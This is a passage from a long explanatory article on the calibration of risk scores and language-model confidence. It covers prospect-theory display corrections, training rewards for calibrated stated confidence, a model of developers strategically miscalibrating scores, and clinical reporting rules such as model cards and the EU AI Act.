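Nizri and colleagues took γ = 0.71 from a survey of Americans. With that value, people treat a 10% chance like 17% and a 90% chance like 79%. The correction runs the formula backwards, to find the number that people will read as the true one. A calibrated 20% appears on the screen as 13%, and a calibrated 80% as 94%. (The paper's approximate formula goes slightly above 100% for a probability of 95%, so a real display would need a cap.)

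Two experiments compared five versions of a neural network's predictions: uncalibrated, calibrated, uncalibrated with the correction, calibrated with the correction, and a control that showed corrected numbers followed by random outcomes. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and could earn small bonuses for good decisions. Each person saw 20 cases, all with the same version of the predictions.

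Calibration alone barely changed the correlation between people's decisions and the predictions, raising it slightly for rain and lowering it slightly for loans. Adding the correction to the calibrated scores raised the correlation significantly in both experiments, though for loans it was not significantly higher than with corrected uncalibrated scores. People reported about the same trust in every version except the random one.

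This is weaker evidence against calibration than it seems, because the errors that calibration fixes barely affect correlation. If every forecast is ten points too high and everyone becomes slightly more willing to cancel, the correlation stays the same, though many people may cancel needlessly. Recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but the method kept the scores in the same order. Li and colleagues measured whether people ended up with the right answer, and found that a ten-point error in confidence lowered their accuracy by about 5 points. A higher correlation shows that people relied more on the predictions, which is appropriate only as far as the predictions are good, so it doesn't prove that the corrected numbers led to better decisions.

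### Advice made overconfident on purpose

An earlier experiment went further and improved people's answers by making calibrated advice less calibrated. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people changed their answers only about half the time after seeing advice. They trained a model of this behaviour on thousands of responses, then used it to choose the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. This confidence was much higher than the original. Compared with the unmodified advice, the new version raised accuracy in nearly all of the four tasks tested on Americans. Among British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points for dating paintings and 1.7 points for naming cities.

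The method worked because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. For paintings, the advice was right about 90% of the time, while people on their own were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. In the simulations, the benefit shrank from 3.1 points to 0.7 as the accuracy of the advice fell from 85% to 75%. This fits with the experiment by Li and colleagues, where an AI with 70% accuracy helped more when it wasn't overconfident. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested no experts, and they say the method can mislead users and isn't ready for practical use.

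### Whose decision a corrected number serves

Both methods change the number to change what the user does, but the prospect-theory correction doesn't necessarily give the developer back the influence that calibration took away. Suppose the doctors at clinic A, where the threshold is 10%, interpret probabilities as the formula predicts. They read a score of 5% as almost 11%, so they treat everyone, and the three-group model makes no difference to their decisions. If the display shows 1.6% instead, they leave that group untreated, which is the right choice given the clinic's own costs. The developer still doesn't need to know those costs.

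But this works only for readers whose responses to probabilities fit the formula. If a clinic's software compares scores with a threshold of 3%, a stated risk of 1.6% would lead the clinic to turn away patients whose real risk is 5%. It is also hard to tell from someone's decisions whether they have misread a probability. A doctor who treats at 5% may be overestimating the risk, or may dread a missed case more than the clinic's official figures allow. In the second case, the correction overrides a value judgement that is the doctor's to make.

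Vodrahalli and colleagues' method returns influence over the decision to the developer. Someone has to define a good final answer in order to choose the displayed confidence, and Vodrahalli and colleagues used log loss. They suggest a different loss that penalizes some mistakes heavily, but the developer would still choose it. A developer makes the same choice by shipping a "high risk" flag, except that a flag doesn't look like a probability. The method may also depend on users not knowing about it, since Li and colleagues' participants trusted an AI less once they learned that it was overconfident.

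A developer can avoid most of this by shipping the calibrated score and making any correction a separate display setting that the clinic can inspect and switch off. The clinic can still check the original scores against outcomes. It can also enter its own threshold and have the software show whether a patient's risk is above it, so nobody has to judge by feel how serious a 5% risk is. The doctor would still have to decide whether an examination justifies moving a patient across the threshold.

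## Confidence reported by language models

Each model described so far predicts one event that its developer chose, but a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can be used for many tasks. One hospital may use it to summarise letters and another to suggest diagnoses, so the developer can't list every task, let alone how much harm an error would do in each. Users can still ask the model for the probability that a given answer is correct. If these probabilities are calibrated, the threshold rule still applies. A hospital that considers a wrong answer 19 times as harmful as a right one is useful should rely only on answers with a probability above 95% and have staff check the rest.

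### Three sources of a probability

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of estimating a language model's confidence in medical consultations and sorts them into three types:

| Source | How a user gets it | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | read off the probability of each token in the answer | the model writing this exact wording |
| Agreement | ask the same question many times and count the most common answer | the model giving the same answer again |
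| Stated confidence | ask the model to add a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure" | the answer being correct, if we take the words at face value |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. The probability of a whole wording is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the capital of France. Suppose a model writes "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 15% of the time. The model names Paris 95% of the time, even though no single wording has a probability above 50%.

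Agreement between a model's repeated answers solves the problem of wording, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model can repeat a common myth every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement to measure the confidence of several models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on clinical problems and found them overconfident.

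Only stated confidence refers to correctness, but the model generates the percentage as it generates any other text. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that stated confidence follows a different, almost unrelated signal. Adjusting the internal activity so that the stated number matched the well-calibrated signal made the number much better calibrated.

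The sources can give very different numbers for the same answers. In tests of small models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than confidence based on token probabilities. Researchers disagree about which source is best calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how they compare them.

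### Before and after post-training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, usually by minimising log loss. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and produce answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

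OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning, using multiple-choice questions. The answer to each is a single token (A, B, C or D), so differences in wording don't matter. The plots, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. GPT-4's token probabilities could still be informative. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam, answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

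Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why pretraining calibrates a model. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model gives one answer a total probability of 70% across all its wordings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from those wordings would lower the log loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

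More than 650 experiments tested this by measuring agreement among 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, even small ones. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of one Mistral model suggests that the training loss is the cause. The pretrained version and a version trained further on example answers both used log loss, and both were better calibrated than the third version. Developers had also trained the third version to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, using a loss that isn't proper.

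Writing out reasoning before answering can also worsen a model's calibration, because the answer then depends on steps the model hasn't yet written. On school mathematics problems, pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different answer.

The confidence a model reports can also depend on how the user asks. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models report more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Models may also shift their confidence towards the user's opinion, so a model could report higher confidence in a diagnosis if the doctor mentions suspecting it.

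### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent models are still more often overconfident than underconfident, but the size of the error varies greatly with the task. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The average ECE was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, at 90.4%, but was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094.

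The average ECE across models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Some of this error is due to chance. On 100 questions, a model that always stated 90% confidence and had a 90% chance of being right each time would typically show an ECE of about 0.02. An error of that size is too small to explain the gap between the specialties, so a hospital can't assume that a low overall ECE applies to its own department.

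Calibration is much worse on obscure facts. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on questions about particular cultures and found expected calibration errors from 0.34 for GPT-5.2 to 0.68 for Qwen3-Next. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported confidence above 90%.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, though its squared error of 0.103 was among the lowest. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would give an error of 0.1875. Five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

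In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models act as financial analysts and find facts in a folder of documents. Some folders held only the relevant documents, while others also held many irrelevant ones. The table covers answers for which the model gave a numerical confidence.

| Model | Folder | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
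| GPT-5.6 Sol | everything | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | relevant documents only | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | everything | 88.2% | 80.5% |

The test had only 41 questions, each asked three times. The automatic grader also sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their format, so the true gaps are probably smaller. But GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was at least 90% for every answer in the first row, so it was little help in finding the mistakes.

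Models' forecasts of their own success can also be wrong for tasks they haven't yet tried. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after checks, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Calibrated forecasts would remain calibrated when restricted to those of at least 50%, so the selection doesn't explain the gap.

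The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not whether a problem is worth attempting.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

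They propose stating a threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. This is the treatment threshold again, with a benefit of 1 and a harm of t/(1 − t).

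Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but that harm differs between users. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the threshold stated in the question so that it can vary. To do well at every threshold, a model has to distinguish answers that are 60% likely to be right from those that are 80% or 95% likely, which is what users need when mistakes harm some of them more than others.

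Right/wrong grading explains why a model guesses instead of abstaining, but it explains inflated confidence percentages less directly. The grade ignores stated confidence, so training on it does nothing to correct those percentages. Scale AI's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, reports a calibration error based on stated confidence but ranks models by accuracy.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

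Developers can instead include the stated confidence in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this as follows:

1. The model reads a question and writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q.
2. A program compares the answer with the known correct one and sets y to 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. The model receives the reward y − (q − y)².
4. Reinforcement learning makes outputs with higher rewards more likely.

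A correct answer stated at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong one loses 0.81 if the model stated 90%, but only 0.01 if it stated 10%. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence to state is therefore p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

With some proper losses, such as log loss, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than a real attempt. Under log loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, even if its confidence is stated correctly, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% confidence earns zero. Squared error avoids this because its penalty can't exceed 1.

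Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often lack the evidence for an answer. They tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Version | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | ECE |
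|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right/wrong reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On similar questions, the new reward almost removed the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence could also have a low ECE. But the AUC of the stated confidence rose from 0.50 with the right/wrong reward to 0.69 with the new one, so right answers now tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

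The result on unfamiliar questions matters more for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't train it on every user's task. The ECE of 0.21 is less than half that of the right/wrong version, but still too large for a hospital to rely on the stated percentages. The method also needs answers that a program can mark right or wrong, which rules out much of what doctors would ask a model to write. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

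### Linguistic calibration

A clinical note may contain a dozen claims, some with percentages and others with words such as "probably". *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) judges such a text by what readers can predict from it. A reader reads the text, then assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, such as which disease the patient has. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's probabilities are calibrated. The theorem then applies to the reader, who can choose a treatment based on how bad they consider each possible outcome.

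In one example, a model that is unsure of a diagnosis writes that condition A has a 60% chance and that B and C are also possible. This gives the doctor more useful information than a confident statement of A or a refusal to answer.

In training, the model first writes many paragraphs in reply to the same request. A second model summarises them in one paragraph, basing its confidence in each claim on how often the claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band as the answer to a music question, the summary states about 90% confidence in that answer. The original model then learns to write such summaries directly.

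In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph, and a program standing in for the reader uses it to assign probabilities to the answers to a question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the program assigns to the correct answer. Log loss is safe here because a deliberately wrong paragraph would lower that probability and therefore the reward.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in this way on trivia questions. People who read its answers made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read answers from a version trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least about as accurate. The same was true of simulated readers on science and biomedical questions that the model hadn't been trained on. The confidence levels also covered a wide range, so the model wasn't just repeating its average accuracy.

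The guarantee depends on how the reader interprets the text, though. A text that is calibrated for someone who takes "fairly sure" to mean 70% is miscalibrated for someone who takes it to mean 90%. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. A doctor wouldn't ignore that knowledge, and combining the text with other evidence raises the double-counting problems described in the previous section.

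### What customers can see and recalibrate

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, noted that developers of proprietary models often restrict access to token probabilities. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can see all the token probabilities.

Access to token probabilities varies with the model and its settings. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support them. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, this has been so since o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In January 2026 a user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that those two models did return token probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when the user also required the answer in a fixed format. For Gemini, a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility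 and logprobs* states that Google doesn't support token probabilities through the interface it offers for software written for OpenAI's models. Google's own interface may differ. These are forum posts rather than formal policies, and access may have changed since, so a hospital should test the exact model and settings it plans to use.

Losing token probabilities may matter less than it seems when a model reasons before answering. Damani and colleagues found that their model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer had high probabilities whether it was right or wrong, and the ECE was 0.36. But these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.72, better than stated confidence did on similar questions, so a hospital with access to them could still have recalibrated them.

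A hospital without access to token probabilities can recalibrate stated confidence or agreement using the methods described earlier for risk scores. It must keep the task, instructions and model version the same, and have staff mark a few hundred answers as right or wrong. If about 80% of 400 answers are right, the estimate of overall accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Estimating accuracy separately for each confidence level or specialty requires more marked answers.

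Recalibration helps little if the model states nearly the same number every time. A hospital whose results matched the first row of Sánchez's table would relabel nearly every answer as 83%, and if it accepted only answers rated 95% or higher without checking, it would have to check them all. Agreement among repeated answers may better separate right answers from wrong ones, but asking each question 20 times costs about 20 times as much. The hospital could also train a small model to predict which answers are right, as in the third row of Damani and colleagues' table. Their version did much worse on unfamiliar questions, so the hospital would need answers marked right or wrong for each new task.

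Even a calibrated confidence in a suggested diagnosis does not show how likely each alternative is, which is the limit of top-label calibration described earlier. A hospital concerned about blood clots in the lung can instead ask the language model for the probability of a clot in every patient and check those probabilities against later diagnoses, as it would with any other risk score.

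## What developers can be made to show

A clinic that buys a model often has only the developer's word that the scores are calibrated. The developer may have made an honest mistake, such as testing the model on too few patients. It may also have an interest in what the clinic does, as a drug company would if it supplied a risk score for the disease its drug treats. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, which is running in six American states, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out that the vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denied requests.

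### Steering a user within an allowed error

Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out what a self-interested developer would do if it had to keep its calibration error below a limit. Their model has one developer and one user:

1. The rules set a limit on the expected calibration error (ECE).
2. The developer, who knows the true risk of every type of patient, designs a predictor that stays within the limit.
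3. A patient arrives. The developer sees the patient's type, and the user sees only the score.
4. The user takes the score as the true probability and chooses the best action for it.
5. The outcome follows, and each side gets its own payoff.

Suppose the developer of the three-group model earns a fee for every patient that clinic B treats. The clinic's threshold is 30%. If the developer reports the scores honestly, as 5%, 20% and 60%, the clinic treats only the 200 patients in the top group. The developer could instead report 30% for the 300 patients in the middle group, which is just high enough for the clinic to treat them. Their scores would be 10 percentage points too high, so the ECE would be 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. The clinic would treat 500 patients, and its gain would fall from 600 to 300.

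The developer can do better by giving the same score to patients with very different risks. The 200 patients at 60% risk are 30 points above the threshold, enough to offset all 300 patients at 20% and another 120 at 5% if the developer scores them all at 30%. Of these 620 patients, 186 have the event, which is exactly 30%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the clinic treats all 620.

An allowed error of 0.03 comes to a total of 30 across 1,000 patients. Scoring a low-risk patient at 30% instead of 5% adds 0.25 to the total error, so the developer can do this for 120 more low-risk patients.

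| What the developer reports | ECE | Patients treated | Clinic B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's true risk | 0 | 200 | 600 |
| 30% for the middle group | 0.03 | 500 | 300 |
| 30% for a blend of all three groups | 0 | 620 | 0 |
| 30% for the blend and 120 more low-risk patients | 0.03 | 740 | −300 |

The last row is the best that the developer can do. (Feng and Tang assume that a user exactly on the threshold does what the developer prefers. A real developer could aim slightly above it.)

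They prove that the optimal predictor always has this form when the user has two actions and the developer always prefers the same one. Patients with the lowest risks get accurate scores, and everyone above some level of risk gets the threshold as their score. If the limit on ECE is loose enough, every patient gets the threshold. For clinic B, the limit has to be at least 0.095, which is the gap between the threshold and the overall event rate of 20.5%.

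A developer with more complicated interests may distort scores at both ends of the range. Feng and Tang prove that, if the developer's payoff depends only on the score it reports, at least one optimal predictor has low scores that are too low, high scores that are too high and accurate scores in between. The developer uses its permitted error where each point of error raises its payoff the most.

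Neural networks also often give scores that are too extreme. Feng and Tang suggest that their result explains this if the training loss is substituted for the developer's interests. The explanation is partial at best, because their result assumes payoffs that don't depend on the outcome, and a training loss does. Still, because the two patterns are similar, a user can't tell from exaggerated scores alone whether the developer intended the exaggeration.

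### What this means for setting a tolerance

Clinic B's gain falls by 900 between the first row of the table and the last. Blending accounts for 600 of that and causes no calibration error, so the clinic would have lost that much even if the allowed error were zero. The developer made the scores less refined by blending them, and a calibration limit doesn't prevent that. The theorem still holds, since no other use of the blended scores would serve the clinic better.

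A buyer therefore needs evidence of discrimination as well as calibration. The perfectly calibrated blend lowers the AUC from 0.81 to 0.68. A buyer can tell that 0.68 is poor only by knowing what other models achieve, so it helps to compare several. A large cluster of patients scoring at or just above a common threshold is also suspicious.

Calibration within groups is a more direct defence. Suppose the 200 high-risk patients have a raised blood marker that the others lack. A test restricted to patients with the marker would show that 60% of those scored at 30% have the event. A developer whose scores must be calibrated for each such group is less able to give high-risk and lower-risk patients the same score, provided that the listed groups separate them. Feng and Tang leave extending their model to multicalibration for later work.

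Limiting the largest error instead of the average one helps only a little. If no score could be wrong by more than 3 points, the developer could still get about 704 patients treated, compared with 740 under the average limit. Counting events among the patients it treats is more useful to the clinic. In the last row of the table, 25.9% of them have the event, which is below the clinic's threshold, so the clinic would do better without the model.

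In practice, a regulator can't set the limit on measured miscalibration at zero, because chance makes even a perfectly calibrated model look slightly miscalibrated in a test. A developer who knows the limit can deliberately miscalibrate a model slightly and stay within it, though larger tests allow a tighter limit, which leaves less room for this.

Feng and Tang also show that a looser limit can sometimes leave the user better off. In a hypothetical case, half the patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 90%. The developer earns most from scores of 5% or 95%, a little from scores of 50% and nothing from any others. With no allowed error, the developer gives everyone 50%, which is calibrated but doesn't help the user tell the patients apart. With an allowed error of 0.05, it reports 5% and 95%, which are exaggerated but separate the two groups. Whether a looser limit helps depends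 on the developer's interests, and a regulator will rarely know these well enough to use them to set the limit.

The model has a single user with a known threshold. A developer that doesn't know its many users' thresholds has no obvious score to aim for, and the blend that removes all of clinic B's gain removes only 60 of clinic A's 1,300. But a national guideline that sets one threshold for every doctor, as with statins, gives the developer a target.

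### What a handover document should contain

A limit on calibration error has a practical attraction, which Feng and Tang point out. The user doesn't need to know how the model works or guess at the developer's motives, because the developer only has to keep the error within the limit. Anyone with enough scores and outcomes can test that. The developer still has to say what the scores refer to, so a useful handover document would have at least these entries:

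| Entry | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Outcome and time horizon | the exact event, how staff recorded it, and the period the score covers |
| Population and dates | which patients the test included, where and when, and whom it left out |
| Treatment | how many patients received treatment that could prevent the event, and whether the score means risk with it, without it or under current care |
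| Calibration plot | the observed event rate at each level of the score, with intervals and patient numbers |
| Subgroups and sites | the same comparison for each group and each hospital |
| Thresholds | the range of decision thresholds for which the test supports the claim |

It should also give the AUC, the version of the model and the name of whoever ran the test.

The patients an evaluation excludes deserve as much attention as those it includes. Epic recommended ignoring its second sepsis model's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so they had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A hospital that wants help with patients who arrive already very ill would need to know that the published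 figures don't cover them.

Developers seldom report the range of thresholds, but they could work it out from the plot. Suppose the developer of the three-group model tests it on 1,000 new patients and observes exactly the predicted rates. The 95% intervals are about 3% to 7% for the bottom group, 15% to 25% for the middle group and 53% to 67% for the top group. Clinic A's threshold of 10% and clinic B's of 30% fall outside all three intervals, so the test supports treating the same groups as before. Clinic C's threshold of 65% is inside the top interval, so the test can't show whether C should operate on those patients, even though the plot looks perfect. With 4,000 patients, the top interval would shrink to about 57% to 63%, and the test would support C's decision not to operate.

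A single figure for the whole model would not show this difference between the clinics or which scores are wrong. A clinic must identify the wrong scores before it can correct them.

Hospitals often get much less. Wong and colleagues cited a video call with two Epic employees as their source for Epic's own results on the second sepsis model. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The independent test suggests these figures were reasonable, but they don't measure calibration.

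### What checklists and laws ask for

Researchers have the most detailed standards. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, covers papers that develop or test a prediction model. It lists calibration, discrimination and clinical utility as examples of the performance measures to report. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge whether a study's methods are likely to have biased its results, and also treats calibration as part of a proper evaluation. Both tools are for published studies, and neither requires a vendor to publish one.

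Researchers often ignore such standards too. Saelmans and colleagues applied the earlier versions of both tools to their 56 models in clinical use. They judged 86% of the publications to be at high risk of bias and found no mention of the intended users for 17 of the models. Most of the models had no reported calibration check, so including calibration in a checklist evidently doesn't ensure that anyone measures it.

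American law came closer to requiring a handover document. Since January 2025, a vendor whose health record software has federal certification has had to give hospitals a list of 31 facts, often called a model card, about each predictive tool it supplies. *Decision support interventions* (2024) sets out the rule, which covers the tool's purpose, intended patients, training data, known risks and test results. The results must cover "validity" and "fairness" in data from the original source and from elsewhere. The rule doesn't mention calibration, so a vendor could report only an AUC. A vendor could also state that it had no information on outside tests or on how the tool performed in local data.

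The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised the repeal of this rule in October 2026, effective 28 December. ONC's original proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that the final rule also ends the duty to manage each tool's risks, including by monitoring the tool for drift.

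ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Most public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. Some argued that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. The old rule supports this view, since it required access only for "a limited set of identified users". How often doctors open a card while treating patients is therefore a poor measure of its value.

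The savings are also hard to attribute to the cards, because the government's estimate of $1.55 billion covers the entire rule. Pennic explains that the figure is the value of saving $108 million a year indefinitely, discounted at 7%.

ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some of this software if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The law sets no standard for calibration or any other measure of performance, and doctors can't tell from a risk score's inputs alone whether a predicted risk of 20% is accurate.

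The disclosure duties for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act will start in December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 15 requires developers to declare a system's level of accuracy and the measures they used. Article 13 requires instructions that include this information and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Neither article mentions calibration. Article 13 also requires, where applicable, any information users need to interpret the output. For a system that gives a probability, that could reasonably include whether the probability is right, but a developer could argue otherwise.

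The table compares the three most detailed texts with the handover document.

| Entry | TRIPOD+AI | US model card (until 28 December 2026) | EU AI Act, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and time horizon | asks for both | a description of the output | the system's purpose |
| Population and dates | asks for both | population, but no dates | information on data sets, where appropriate |
| Treatment received | where relevant | no | no |
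| Calibration | named | not named | not named |
| Subgroups | yes | as "fairness" | where appropriate |
| Range of thresholds tested | no | no | no |

### Who should do the checking

With the American rule gone, hospitals will have to ask for this information themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to require them again whenever the vendor updates the model. Calibration is the main omission from the old list, so hospitals should add it by name, for a stated event and period, and near the thresholds they plan to use.

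The case for making hospitals check calibration is that they know which patients developed sepsis, by which definition and after what treatment. A vendor can't vouch for calibration among patients it has never seen. A hospital can also test a secret model from its scores alone, and it doesn't share the vendor's interest in a good result. Wong and colleagues found large differences between health systems and conclude that each one should validate the sepsis model itself.

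A buyer that keeps records can learn how its vendors perform, as Medicare did in its WISeR pilot. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and denials that seemed wrong. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total approved to 84%. The software may be meant to pass doubtful cases to people, so those approvals don't necessarily mean it made errors. The public learned of these findings only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records.

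Many hospitals don't do such checks. In *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to have evaluated their models. The survey asked about accuracy in general, so the share that had checked calibration may well be lower.

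These figures are the best argument for putting the burden of testing on vendors. If each hospital has to test the model itself, patients at poorer and independent hospitals get the least protection. Those hospitals also tend to have too few events for a precise test. A vendor can spread the cost of one careful study over hundreds of customers, and only the vendor can change the model's design if the study reveals a fault. The vendor also knows how it trained the model, which hospitals cannot work out from the scores.

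The vendor still needs outcomes from its customers to run that study, and a reason to publish a bad result. One workable arrangement is for the vendor to supply the raw scores and the handover document, and for hospitals to send back outcomes under an agreed definition. An independent body could then pool the data and publish the model's calibration at each site. A small hospital that couldn't test the model alone could look at the results from similar hospitals. It would need only enough local records to notice if its overall event rate was far from the predicted rate. Sharing outcomes raises privacy and legal problems, but the body would need only a score, an outcome, a date and a few group labels for each patient.
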